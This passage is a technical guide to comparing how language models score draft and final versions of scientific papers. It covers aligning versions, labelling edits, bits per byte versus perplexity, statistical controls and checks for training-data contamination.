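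Suppose a draft has 100 paragraphs and the last match was paragraph 20. Paragraph 21 has an overlap of 0.30 and loses nothing, so it scores 0.30. Paragraph 61 has an overlap of 0.55 but loses 0.40 for being 40 places past paragraph 21, so it scores 0.15. The program picks paragraph 21, which is usually right. But if the author had moved paragraph 61 forward and edited it enough to lower the overlap to 0.45, it would score 0.05. If nothing else matched, the program would record one deleted paragraph and one new one.

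PDF conversion can also split a paragraph at a page break in one version only, so the program checks whether joining neighbouring paragraphs improves the match. After this, an average revision in ARIES breaks down as follows (the shares add up to 99% because of rounding).

| Paragraphs | Share |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% |
| Minor edits (fewer than 10 tokens changed, usually typos or grammar) | 14% |
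| Major edits | 14% |
| Deleted | 8% |
| New | 23% |

Only the two middle groups, 28% of the paragraphs, offer two wordings of the same passage.

Within matched sections, Tan and Lee compared sentences by the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. They gave rare words more weight and divided by the total weight of the heavier sentence. The two example sentences share 13 of 18 words, so they would score 0.72 if all words weighed the same. Suppose the final paper's abstract also contains "On long documents, the method is clearly better than the baseline." That sentence shares only six words with the draft sentence in the same order and would score 0.33, so the program would choose the correct match.

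For CASIMIR, Jourdan and colleagues used Bertalign, which compares sentences by meaning. Its developers had reported 99% accuracy, but accuracy was 89.7% in the hand check on CASIMIR. Part of the drop may be because Bertalign was designed to match Chinese literary texts with their English translations, and translators usually keep nearly every sentence. For a smaller corpus, the method Ruan and colleagues used is safer. Their program set aside identical sentences and proposed matches for the others, and annotators corrected the matches.

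### Finding the words that differ

A standard comparison program finds the smallest set of insertions and deletions that turns one sentence into the other. On the example it would report five changes:

- "40" is new.
- "works much" becomes "is clearly".
- "then" becomes "than".
- ", see Figure" becomes "(Fig."
- A closing bracket appears after the 3.

The last two are a single change, which the program splits because the "3" between them stayed the same. Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 113 student essays in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*. Annotators judged whether the two operations in each of 4,344 neighbouring pairs served the same purpose. A rule that joins changes with no unchanged text between them scored 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5, given instructions and sometimes examples, did no better, and a smaller model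 trained on the task reached 0.859. The simple rule is probably good enough for most purposes, although it would count the bracket as a separate change. Treating every operation as independent evidence overstates how certain the result is, so it is better to calculate the uncertainty by paper rather than by operation.

Jiang and colleagues object that standard comparison programs ignore meaning and can lump unrelated changes together. They started instead from the word-matching program by Lan and colleagues and corrected its output by hand. Lan and colleagues report that this program scores 97.3 out of 100 on pairs of arXiv sentences, but most of the matches are between identical words. For words that differ, which are the ones at an edit site, the score is 81.1. The program matched every word correctly in 62.5% of the pairs. Jourdan and colleagues used a standard comparison program for CASIMIR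 and say they have no figure for its accuracy.

### Labelling the purpose of each edit

CASIMIR labels edits with the four broad categories that Jiang and colleagues defined for arXivEdits, using a classifier trained on their data. The example contains one edit of each kind.

| Edit in the example | Label | Share of CASIMIR's edits | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40" added | Content | 42.0% | Separate analysis of new material |
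| "then" to "than" | Grammar and typos | 22.7% | Separate analysis, as weak evidence |
| ", see Figure 3" to "(Fig. 3)" | Format | 20.4% | Control |
| "works much" to "is clearly" | Language | 14.9% | Main comparison of wording |

People don't fully agree on these labels either. With the language label divided into four, Jiang and colleagues' two trained annotators reached an agreement of 0.67, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Merging those four labels raised it to 0.81. The classifier was right 84.4% of the time on Jiang and colleagues' data and, according to Jourdan and colleagues, 80.6% of the time on CASIMIR.

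Two of the labels are also unclear. Jourdan and colleagues noticed, when they tested revision programs on the corpus, that many "content" edits were heavy rewrites that added no new information. Discarding all "content" edits would therefore lose some of the most interesting rewording. They also suspect that some "format" edits are left over from PDF conversion.

### What the errors do to a small difference

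The hand check covered 369 sentences from six pairs of versions. If those sentences were independent, the alignment's true accuracy would probably lie between 87% and 93%. The real range is wider, because one badly converted PDF can spoil dozens of sentences at once. If alignment and labelling errors are unrelated, about 72% of edits (0.897 × 0.806) are both matched and labelled correctly.

The effect of the alignment errors depends on whether they favour one version. Suppose a model gives the final version the higher probability in 55% of correctly matched pairs and in half of the wrongly matched ones. The observed rate will then be 0.897 × 55% + 0.103 × 50%, or 54.5%. The lead over 50% shrinks by a tenth, so detecting it equally well takes about 24% more pairs. CASIMIR can easily supply them, since it has 3.7 million edited sentence pairs.

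Errors that favour one version are much worse. Let $d$ be the average score of the final version minus that of the draft in correct pairs, and $b$ the same difference in wrong pairs. The observed difference is

$$0.897\,d + 0.103\,b$$

If $b$ has the opposite sign to $d$ and is more than 8.7 times as large, the comparison favors the wrong version. This can happen when the true difference is small. For example, the final version might be better by 0.01 bits per byte, but if most wrong pairs match a complete draft sentence with a final sentence that the PDF converter cut in half, the final version could look worse by 0.15 on the wrong pairs. The observed difference would then be about −0.006, which wrongly favors the draft, and more data would only make that result look more certain.

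Label errors can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. For example, a model might have no preference between wordings but favour the final version in 60% of content edits. If 19.4% of the edits labelled "language" were really content edits, the model would favour the final version in 51.9% of that group, which would easily be statistically significant in a corpus of this size. The share of mislabelled edits could be higher, since Jourdan and colleagues report only overall accuracy and "language" is the rarest label. The best protection is to check a few hundred pairs of each kind by hand and see whether the result holds for those pairs alone.

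### Keeping new material apart from rewording

A final version may include experimental results that the draft lacked because nobody had run the experiment yet. A model that scores the final version higher might only be responding to a more complete study. New facts can also lower the score. A specific number such as "40" is hard to predict, so adding it lowers the sentence's log-likelihood even if every reader thinks the sentence has improved. If such edits are mixed with rewording, a model may score drafts higher only because final versions are more specific.

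Reviewers' requests mostly lead to additions of this kind. In ARIES, D'Arcy and colleagues found that an edit made in response to a comment added 89 tokens and deleted 12 on average. About 71% of these edits only added text, though the figure is inexact because the reported shares total more than 100%. The most common request, made in 42% of comments, was to explain some detail of the method or findings.

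Requested edits can't yet all be removed automatically. D'Arcy and colleagues wrote a program that links reviewers' comments to edits, relying on authors' habit of quoting a comment in their reply and then describing the change in similar words. Of 50 links the program found, 46 were correct, but on papers they had already labelled by hand, it found only 2% of the links. A corpus cleaned this way would still contain nearly all of its requested edits. It is more practical to treat every paragraph added after the reviews as possibly requested and to analyse those paragraphs separately.

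Some sentences mix new facts with rewording, as the example does. A researcher can isolate the rewording by making the other edits to the draft first:

> Adjusted draft: "We tested the method on 40 long documents, and it works much better than the baseline (Fig. 3)."

The adjusted sentence differs from the final version only in "works much" and "is clearly". One drawback is that the author never wrote this sentence. The method also fails when one edit depends on another. For example, the "grammar" label includes corrections that another change made necessary.

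A simpler policy is to keep only sentences that are nearly identical in both versions, since they are easy to match and the edits are easy to see. But reworded sentences made up only 29% of the changes that Jiang and colleagues counted in arXivEdits, and a filter for near-identical pairs would discard many of those as well. The remaining edits would mostly be to spelling and word choice, and the sample would leave out deleted digressions, new explanations and rebuilt paragraphs. A model that wrote polished sentences in a rambling order could look exactly like a published author on such a sample. It is better to keep the larger changes as a separate group, and to fix the rules for discarding pairs before computing any scores, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the result.

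### Unchanged text on Wikipedia

*TiC-LM* also separates changed from unchanged text, because it tests whether models learn new facts without forgetting old ones. Li and colleagues compared successive archived copies of English Wikipedia from 2014 to 2024. Their program lowercased the text, removed the punctuation and compared each article's paragraphs, then the sentences within changed paragraphs. Articles missing from the earlier copy counted as entirely changed. This gave 61 monthly sets, each with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages. They measured perplexity only on proper nouns, since these often carry the facts.

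A test of drafts and final versions could reuse most of this procedure, with some alterations. Li and colleagues stored only the new wording of a changed sentence, but the test also needs the old wording. Ignoring capitals and punctuation hides some minor copy-editing that a researcher may want to keep. The focus on proper nouns also has to be reversed, because a pair in which a name or a number differs probably reflects a change in the world and belongs with the new facts. The unchanged passages can serve as a control as they are.

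### Control pairs

Control pairs show how much scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the stage of writing. An unchanged passage gets exactly the same score in both versions if the model is given the same text before it. If the model is given each version's own preceding text, any difference in score must come from that text. If unchanged passages score 0.01 bits per byte better in final versions, an equal gain for reworded passages would not be evidence that the new wording itself scores better.

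Format-only edits provide another control. In the example, the researcher would change ", see Figure 3" to "(Fig. 3)" and nothing else. If a model reacts to that change as strongly as to the "is clearly" edit, it may be responding to a journal's house style. In CASIMIR, format-only pairs would also reveal some of the damage from PDF conversion, as long as the researcher doesn't clean them more thoroughly than the other pairs.

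The third control is a random change of the same size as the real edit. The author replaced two words, so the researcher replaces two words of the adjusted draft with synonyms:

> Control: "We tried the method on 40 long papers, and it works much better than the baseline (Fig. 3)."

If the author's edit raises the score of the adjusted draft and random synonym substitutions usually lower it, the gain does not come just from changing any two words. Synonyms from a thesaurus tend to be rarer than the original words, which lowers the score by itself, so the replacements should be about as common as the words they replace. They should also come from a word list or a person, because the model under test would naturally assign high probability to synonyms it had generated.

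## Scoring both versions with a model's probabilities

Scoring a matched pair is simple, since a program only has to run each version through the model and compute its log-likelihood. Comparing the scores fairly is harder, because the versions often differ in length and content, and a text can be more probable for reasons unrelated to revision. The examples below assume that the model hasn't memorised either version and that it is a base model, since post-training alters the probabilities.

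### Log-likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte

The total log-likelihood of a text $x$ with $N$ tokens is

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) converts it to bits. The total is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

Perplexity averages over the tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

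$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{L(x)}{N}\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Perplexity can mislead when the two versions split into different numbers of tokens. Suppose "committee" is a single token with a log-probability of −6.0, while the misspelling "comittee" splits into three tokens with log-probabilities of −5.0, −3.0 and −0.2 (all invented numbers). The misspelling totals −8.2, so it is about one-ninth as probable as the correct spelling. But its perplexity is only about 15, compared with 403 for the correct spelling, because perplexity averages over tokens and the last two were easier to predict once the word had begun. A researcher comparing perplexities would wrongly conclude that the model assigns the misspelling a higher probability.

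Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

$$\text{BPB}(x) = \frac{-L(x)}{B(x)\,\ln 2}$$

$B(x)$ is the number of bytes in $x$. The correct spelling now has the better score, 0.96 compared with 1.48 for the typo. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte, but a curly quotation mark or a long dash takes three in the usual encoding, so the researcher should convert such marks to the same form in both versions.

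For each pair, the quantity to analyse is the paired difference, draft minus final:

$$d = \text{BPB}(\text{draft}) - \text{BPB}(\text{final})$$

A positive $d$ means that the final version was more predictable to the model. The sign is easy to get wrong, because subtracting log-likelihoods in the same order gives a negative number when the final version is more probable.

### When length reverses the verdict

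Here is an invented pair in which the author made the text longer.

| | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 bytes | 680 bytes |
| Total log-likelihood | −310 nats | −330 nats |
| The same in bits | −447 | −476 |
| Bits per byte | 0.745 | 0.700 |

The model assigns the draft a total log probability 20 nats higher than the final version's, but the final version averages 0.045 fewer bits per byte. Both calculations are correct. They favour different versions because the final version's extra 80 bytes lower its total log probability, while bits per byte adjusts for length.

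Bits per byte still isn't a neutral measure, because adding or cutting predictable text changes the average. Suppose the author changed nothing in the draft except to add an 80-byte stock sentence at the end about how the rest of the paper is organised. If the model's total loss on that sentence is 20 nats, it averages 0.36 bits per byte, about half the draft's average. The final version would then score better than the draft, although it still contains every sentence of the draft word for word. If the author had instead cut the same sentence from the draft, the final version would score worse.

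Longer texts also have a small advantage because a model usually predicts text better when it has more preceding context. Whole-text scores are therefore most informative when the versions are close in length. For other pairs, it is better to score the places where the author made changes.

### Scoring an edit and the text after it

At an edit site, each version consists of a shared opening $c$, the edited words $v$, and the text $r$ that follows and is the same in both versions. The log-likelihood splits accordingly:

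$$\ln p(c, v, r) = \ln p(c) + \ln p(v \mid c) + \ln p(r \mid c, v)$$

The first term is the same for both versions, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The second measures how well the edited words fit the text before them. The third measures how the edit affects the probability of the text after it, which a left-to-right model can account for only when it reaches those later words.

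The example sentence from the alignment stage shows why both terms matter. In the adjusted draft, the method "works much better than the baseline (Fig. 3)", and the final version replaces "works much" with "is clearly". Both phrases are ten bytes long, so no length correction is needed. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Part of the sentence | Draft ("works much") | Final version ("is clearly") |
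|---|---|---|
| The edited words | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| "better" | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| "than the baseline (Fig. 3)." | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Total | −13.3 | −14.5 |

The final version scores 0.4 nats higher on the edited words alone. But "better" is almost certain after "much", while many other words could follow "clearly", so the draft scores 1.2 nats higher on the whole sentence. The total shows which sentence is more probable under the model. The score for the edited words alone is closer to what happens when the model writes, because it generates those words before the rest of the sentence. It makes sense to report both scores.

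The researcher must also decide how much of the following text to include in the score. An edit's effect on the probabilities of later words usually fades after a sentence or two, while small irrelevant fluctuations keep adding up. A fixed limit, such as the end of the sentence or the next 50 tokens, works well as long as the researcher sets it before seeing any scores.

Additions need different treatment. If the author inserted a sentence, the draft has no edited words to score, and the final version pays for every word of the insertion. The total therefore penalises every addition and rewards every deletion unless the text that follows becomes much easier or harder to predict. Since additions were the most common change in the arXiv papers that Jiang and colleagues examined, a test based on totals would lean heavily towards drafts. A fairer measure is how much the insertion helps the model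 predict the text after it:

$$\ln p(r \mid c, a) - \ln p(r \mid c)$$

where $a$ is the added sentence. Almost any sentence on the same subject will help a little, so the gain has to be larger than the gain from a control sentence of similar length, taken from elsewhere in the paper.

Edits also affect one another's scores. If an author replaced "documents" with "reports" throughout, "reports" will score well in the final version because it has already appeared several times. To separate this effect from the edit itself, the researcher can score both wordings twice, once after the draft's preceding text and once after the final version's. If the same wording scores higher in both contexts, the earlier edits don't explain its lead. If each wording scores higher only in its own context, the scores mostly reflect consistency with the earlier text.

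### A common error in word probabilities

Scoring only the edited words can introduce an error that Pimentel and Meister (2024) found in many published language studies, as described in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. The tokens used by the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral show where a word begins, usually by including the space before it, but not where it ends. The probability of the token " mark" therefore includes the probability of every word that starts with that token, such as "marker" if the model splits it into " mark" and "er".

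To get the probability of the word itself, the researcher has to check that it stops there. In simplified notation, Pimentel and Meister's correction is

$$p(w \mid c) = p(s_w \mid c) \times \frac{P(\text{new word} \mid c, w)}{P(\text{new word} \mid c)}$$

where $s_w$ is the word's tokens and $P(\text{new word} \mid \cdot)$ is the total probability of all tokens that would begin a new word or end the text. The denominator is the same for two words after the same opening, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

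Suppose a draft says "mark" where the final version says "marker". In this invented example, the model gives " mark" a probability of 0.010, then continues with "er" 90% of the time and starts a new word the other 10%. Without correction, "mark" scores 0.010 and "marker" scores 0.009, so the draft seems more probable. "Marker" can never score higher than "mark" this way, because it begins with the token for "mark". The correction multiplies each score by the probability that a new word comes next. This lowers "mark" to 0.001. If a new word follows "marker" 95% of the time, "marker" scores 0.0086, which makes the final version almost nine times as probable as the draft.

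For a series of words, most of the correction cancels, because the numerator for one word is the denominator for the next. In a paired comparison at an edit site, only the numerator for the last word in each span remains. If the researcher also scores the text after the edit, that numerator nearly cancels too, because both versions then end in the same words. The correction hardly affects whole-text scores.

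Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses with GPT-2 and Pythia, including one on four collections of reading times. Correcting the error changed the measurements by a small but statistically significant amount and did not change the earlier studies' conclusions. The error may matter more when comparing drafts with final versions, because the researcher is looking for small differences, and an author who repeatedly replaces longer forms of a word with shorter ones would push the error in the same direction each time. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a word. For instance, if punctuation can begin a word, a comma after "mark" also shows that the word has ended.

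### From one pair to 200 papers

A single pair proves little, so the researcher calculates $d$ for many papers and averages the results. With $n$ papers, a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In an invented example, 200 papers have a mean difference of 0.020 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 divided by the square root of 200, or 0.0071, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.034. The interval excludes zero, so the final versions seem slightly more predictable under the model.

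This calculation treats each paper as one observation. Sentences in one paper have the same authors, subject and copy-editor, and often the same conversion errors, so they tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. Suppose each of the 200 papers had 50 edited sentences, and the standard deviation across sentences were 0.41. Treating all 10,000 sentences as independent would give an interval of 0.012 to 0.028, which is much narrower than 200 papers can justify. It would also give heavily revised papers more weight than lightly revised ones. Averaging within each paper first solves both problems.

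Scoring the same papers with several models adds little independent evidence. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) scored the abstracts of around two million papers with several open models and found that the models ranked them almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. Models may agree less closely on the difference between two versions of the same paper than on scores across papers.

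The percentage of papers in which the final version scores better gives readers a clearer idea of the effect's size than a probability ratio does. If the differences follow a bell curve, that percentage is only about 58%. The ratio can mislead because small differences per byte add up, so large ratios are normal for long texts. Over a 600-byte passage, 0.020 bits per byte adds up to 12 bits, which makes the final version about 4,000 times as probable as a draft of the same length.

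The researcher should also subtract the control pairs' difference from $d$ within each paper before averaging. If these unchanged passages score 0.010 better in the final versions, only half of the 0.020 can come from the rewording. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.10, the corrected average would be 0.010, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.024, which includes zero. Detecting a true difference of 0.010 as reliably as one of 0.020 would take four times as many papers, or 800.

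### Published scores of human corrections

Most of the direct evidence concerns grammar. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) explains that older grammar checkers relied on the idea that improbable sentences are more likely to contain errors. *LM-Critic* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2021) tested this idea on about 600 sentences from Wikipedia, Yahoo! Answers and essays, many of them by learners of English, each paired with a human annotator's correction. The smallest GPT-2 model gave the corrected sentence a higher probability in 94.7% of pairs and the largest in 96.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

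In most of the exceptions, the annotator had added a comma or quotation marks. The scoring probably explains part of this, because Yasunaga and colleagues compared total probabilities, and an added mark is one more thing to predict. In another exception, the annotator had changed "centre" to "center", which is a correction only if the text should follow American spelling.

A rate of about 95% is weak evidence that models resemble final versions, because a model trained only on drafts would also prefer most of these corrections, just as it would prefer "committee" to "comittee". Annotators also made the corrections, and the original writers might have revised their sentences differently.

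In a second, more informative experiment in the same paper, Yasunaga and colleagues made 100 small random alterations to each sentence, such as typos, missing articles and changed word endings. For about a quarter of the correct sentences, GPT-2 gave at least one altered version a higher probability than the original. With 400 alterations, the share rose to 31%. Often the more probable version differed only in tense or in having a plural instead of a singular. So a corrected sentence can easily score higher than the faulty one and still score lower than some other variant. When a final version scores higher than its draft, it may only be the more probable of two wordings that the model would be unlikely to choose.

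The wikiHow scores come closer to real revision. *SemEval-2022 Task 7* (2023) describes a pilot study by Anthonio and Roth of clarifications that editors had inserted into instructions, such as what a step referred to. They had GPT generate alternatives for the same place and ranked them by the perplexity of the whole paragraph. The top-ranked phrase matched the editor's in over 56% of cases, and the editor's phrase ranked in the top ten in 78%. An annotator preferred the editor's phrase in 68% of cases, rated a generated one equally good in 24%, and preferred the generated one in 8%.

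This shows that a model often produces the reviser's wording when it is given the place to insert it. The inserted phrases had appeared earlier in the text, which made the task easier. The figures also only rank possible insertions against each other, so they don't show whether the paragraph was more probable with or without the clarification.

Two studies of revision histories measured something else. Du and colleagues had people compare human revisions with a model's. The judges preferred the human revision overall in 83% of cases and the model's in 7%, with 10% ties, which is a measure of quality and not of probability. Reid and Neubig defined an edit perplexity,

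$$\text{ePPL} = \exp\left(\frac{-\mathcal{L}}{|x| + |e|}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood of the edits, $|x|$ the number of newly written tokens and $|e|$ the number of edit operations. It measures how well a model predicts the next change when it already has the current text. A model could be good at that, having learned what editors tend to fix, and still give the unedited text a higher probability than the edited one.

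No published scores seem to compare preprints with the journal versions of the same papers, although a dedicated search might find some. Ito and colleagues' perplexities for rough and published sentences can't substitute for that comparison, because their rough sentences were back-translations. It is still unknown whether changes of style, structure and argument raise or lower the probability a model assigns to a text.

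### Why probable text isn't necessarily finished text

The main objection to this method is that a text can become more probable by becoming more ordinary. Yasunaga and colleagues point out that a model may give a sentence a high probability just because its words are common. In their example, GPT-2 gave the fragment "Better that it" a higher probability than the correct sentence "Alice likes cats". Good revision often makes a text less probable, as when an author replaces a stock phrase with an exact term or a vague claim with a number.

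Zhang and Evans's results show that probability can be a poor guide to quality. They used only papers that appeared after each model's training cutoff. At seven AI conferences in 2024, the abstracts of 127 award-winning papers had higher perplexity than those of 10,639 other papers under all four models they tried. But retracted papers also had higher perplexity than average (11.99 against 9.19 with Llama-3-8B), so perplexity alone could not distinguish an award-winning abstract from a retracted one. The most prestigious journals published more of the high-perplexity papers in the sciences but fewer in the arts and humanities. All of these are finished papers on different subjects, so much of the variation probably reflects how unusual their content was.

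Text written by models can be much more predictable than finished human prose. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested programs that rewrite machine text to sound human. The human reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2. Output from two versions of BART scored 26.69 and 27.15, while output from the larger Mistral-7B scored only 9.03. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more finished text, since Mistral's output scored far below the human writing it was supposed to imitate.

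*Voice Under Revision* comes closest to testing whether polishing lowers perplexity. Three models rewrote 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, with instructions to improve them while preserving their meaning. The smallest GPT-2 model then scored both versions. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8.

| Model that rewrote the stories | Perplexity of the rewrites | Size of the drop, in standard deviations | Average change in style, in standard deviations |
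|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 0.19 | 1.45 |

All three models made the stories more predictable, so in a test that used the rewrites as final versions, GPT-2 would give the final versions lower perplexity on average. But more revision didn't mean a larger drop in perplexity. GPT-5.4 changed the style least on the study's 13 measures and lowered perplexity most, while Gemini did the reverse. With only three models, that order could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat a fall in perplexity as a measure of polish.

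The stories also complicate the objection about common words. The rewrites were easier to predict than the originals, even though they had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer function words such as "the" and "of", which might be expected to have the opposite effect. Presumably the words came in more conventional combinations. Correcting typos and run-on sentences may also have contributed, as some of the stories were Reddit posts or transcripts of speech. Since models did the rewriting, the result can't show that human revision has the same effect, and human authors may polish their prose without moving it towards what a model would write.

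Zhang and Evans tried to show that perplexity depends on a paper's ideas and not on its phrasing. They replaced one to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms from the WordNet database and recalculated the perplexity. It changed by less than half a standard deviation, which they considered small.

The change was small for their purpose, because they were comparing different papers and the standard deviation measured the spread between papers. Differences between two versions of the same paper are much smaller. If papers varied by 0.15 bits per byte, for example, half a standard deviation would be 0.075, nearly four times the difference of 0.020 in the invented set of 200 papers. Zhang and Evans also recorded only the absolute size of each change, so their check doesn't show whether the synonyms made the text more or less predictable. Trivial changes of wording might therefore produce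 or cancel the whole effect. The random-synonym control pairs can settle this, as long as the researcher keeps the sign of each change.

Subtracting the difference that word frequency alone would predict reduces the influence of common words. Suppose an author changes "utilised" to "used", and the model gives "used" a log-probability 3.0 nats higher in that sentence. If "used" is 60 times as common, frequency alone would predict a lead of 4.1 nats. The actual lead is 1.1 nats smaller, so the edit is no evidence that the context favours the final wording. However, authors often replace a rare word with a common one deliberately, and the correction discounts those improvements along with accidental gains in probability. It also doesn't adjust for conventional combinations of words, which seem to matter more in the rewritten stories.

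### Scoring the model's own samples

Another remedy is to stop treating the higher probability as the winner and to find out how predictable the model's own writing is. The researcher has the model write, say, 50 passages from the same opening, cuts them to the length of the human versions and scores them with the same model. If the samples have a mean of $m$ bits per byte and a standard deviation of $s$, each human version $v$ gets a position relative to them:

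$$z(v) = \frac{\text{BPB}(v) - m}{s}$$

The version with the $z$ closer to zero is the one whose predictability is more typical of the model.

This can change the result for the pair with 0.745 and 0.700 bits per byte. If the samples average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the draft is 0.8 standard deviations above the average and the final version is 0.7 below it. Both are well within the range of the model's writing, and the final version is only slightly closer to the average. If the samples average 0.76 with the same standard deviation, the draft is 0.5 standard deviations below the average and the final version is 2.0 below it. The final version is still more probable, but the draft is the better match because the final version is more predictable than nearly everything the model writes.

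The method helps less when both versions lie on the same side of the samples, and there is reason to expect this. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) scored texts with the model that had generated them. Perplexity was usually lowest for text that came mostly from the model, higher for human text that the model had modified, and higher still for unmodified human text. If the samples for the invented pair averaged 0.50, both human versions would be far above them, and the final version would be nearer only because it is more predictable. The comparison would then repeat the original verdict, but it would also show that neither version is much like the model's own writing.

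Greedy sampling would make the samples much more predictable, so the program should sample tokens strictly according to the model's probabilities. Even then, matching scores in bits per byte show only that the texts are equally predictable. For example, a passage that repeats its point in unusual words and one that argues for it in familiar words can both score 0.72.

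## Checking whether the model has seen one version or helped to write it

Comparing a model's scores for a draft and a final version is unfair if the model's training data included either text, a problem called contamination. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts in its training data, so a model that trained on one version of a paper will tend to score that version better, whether it is the draft or the final version.

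In an invented example, a paper's draft and final version would both score 0.70 bits per byte under a model trained on neither. A second model, trained on the final version, scores that version at 0.62. The draft's score also improves, to 0.65, because the two versions share most of their sentences. The remaining gap of 0.03 comes from the passages the author changed, so a test that scores only those passages increases the effect of contamination.

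A model can appear skilled when it is remembering material from its training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, describes a possible example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in public software. Given only the description of a bug, models named the faulty file in up to 76% of cases, compared with up to 53% in other software projects. The gap suggests that the models remembered the benchmark's projects, but the other projects may also have been harder. Any comparison of familiar and unfamiliar texts raises the same doubt, because the texts may also differ in difficulty.

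### Finding which version a model's probabilities fit best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) shows how to trace versions of a text without access to the training data. Its dataset, WIKISPAN, contains monthly versions of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, excluding topics that had no article in 2016.

For each model, they computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every article in every month. A few values were freakish, for instance because a page had spent a month as a redirect to another page. They therefore discarded the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values for each month and averaged the rest. Then they rescaled the monthly averages $P_m$ to run from 0 to 1:

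$$r_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

$P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 85 monthly averages. The month with $r_m = 0$ is the one whose versions the model predicts best, and Cheng and colleagues call it the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They warn that the low point is often broad, so the date is approximate.

| Model | Wikipedia text in its training data | Lowest perplexity |
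|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia | A copy from March 2020, counted three times, and a small sample of web pages | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | A copy from March 2023, and web pages from five crawls between 2019 and 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | No pages from wikipedia.org, but copies of articles on other sites | Around January 2020 |

The three models in the first row trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their low point matches the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, while RedPajama's low point is almost four years too early. Model size made little difference, since Pythia models from under one billion to 12 billion parameters all had their low point at the same date. The method also gave consistent dates with as few as 100 articles.

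These curves show how contamination could decide the outcome of a test on drafts and final versions. A researcher who paired the 2016 versions of the articles with those of March 2020 would find that Pythia favours final versions. If the researcher instead paired the March 2020 versions of the same articles with those of April 2023, they would find that Pythia favours drafts.

However, the published curves don't show how large a correction to make, because each was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whether perplexity varied by 1% or by 50%. Anyone who uses the method should therefore keep the original values. The most edited articles are also an extreme case, because they cover popular subjects such as film stars and football clubs, and many other sites copy the articles. The effect on an ordinary arXiv paper is probably smaller.

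### Old pages and leftover duplicates

To find out why the dates disagreed, Cheng and colleagues searched training sets totalling nearly four trillion tokens. For each article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents. They counted a document as a copy if its edit distance from some version of the article was less than 20% of its length, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched most closely.

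One cause is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive built by repeatedly downloading a large part of the web. A 2023 crawl includes many Wikipedia articles copied years earlier by sites that never updated them. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, even though its developers had added a fresh copy of Wikipedia.

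The other cause is incomplete removal of duplicates. Developers run programs that delete repeated text, but these can miss copies that differ slightly. FalconRW's data contained two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. In C4, another web collection, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in their spacing. Even exact copies can remain. RedPajama's web pages included the same text about Adam Sandler ten times.

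A comparison of two editions of Pythia supports this explanation. One was trained on the original Pile, and the other on a deduplicated copy without the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The second edition had no sharp minimum at that date, and its best-fitting month was earlier, closer to the dates of the old web copies.

A draft and its final version are near-duplicates, so a thorough deduplication program would delete one and leave the model to train on the other. Better deduplication would therefore not make a model neutral between drafts and final versions. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month's crawl, partly because removing them across months might delete updated pages in which only a few facts had changed.

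### Newer models and their uncertain cutoffs

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found the mismatch in later models too. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, they repeated the WIKISPAN measurement on five models whose training data ended in December 2023. The low points were September and October 2018 for two sizes of OLMo 2, May 2019 for two Llama models, and November 2020 for a third Llama model, which is 37 to 63 months too early. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures for current models could differ.

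The perplexity curve can reach its low point before the training data ends. To estimate the end date better, van Adrichem and colleagues gave base models openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the cutoff to be the first year in which the present and future forms were more probable than the past ones. Across 13 models, this estimate missed the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. A researcher can use both measurements, because the perplexity curve shows which version of an old text is likely to have an advantage, and the verb test shows roughly when new texts become safe to use. The verb test's average error of about ten months is still too large for choosing individual pairs.

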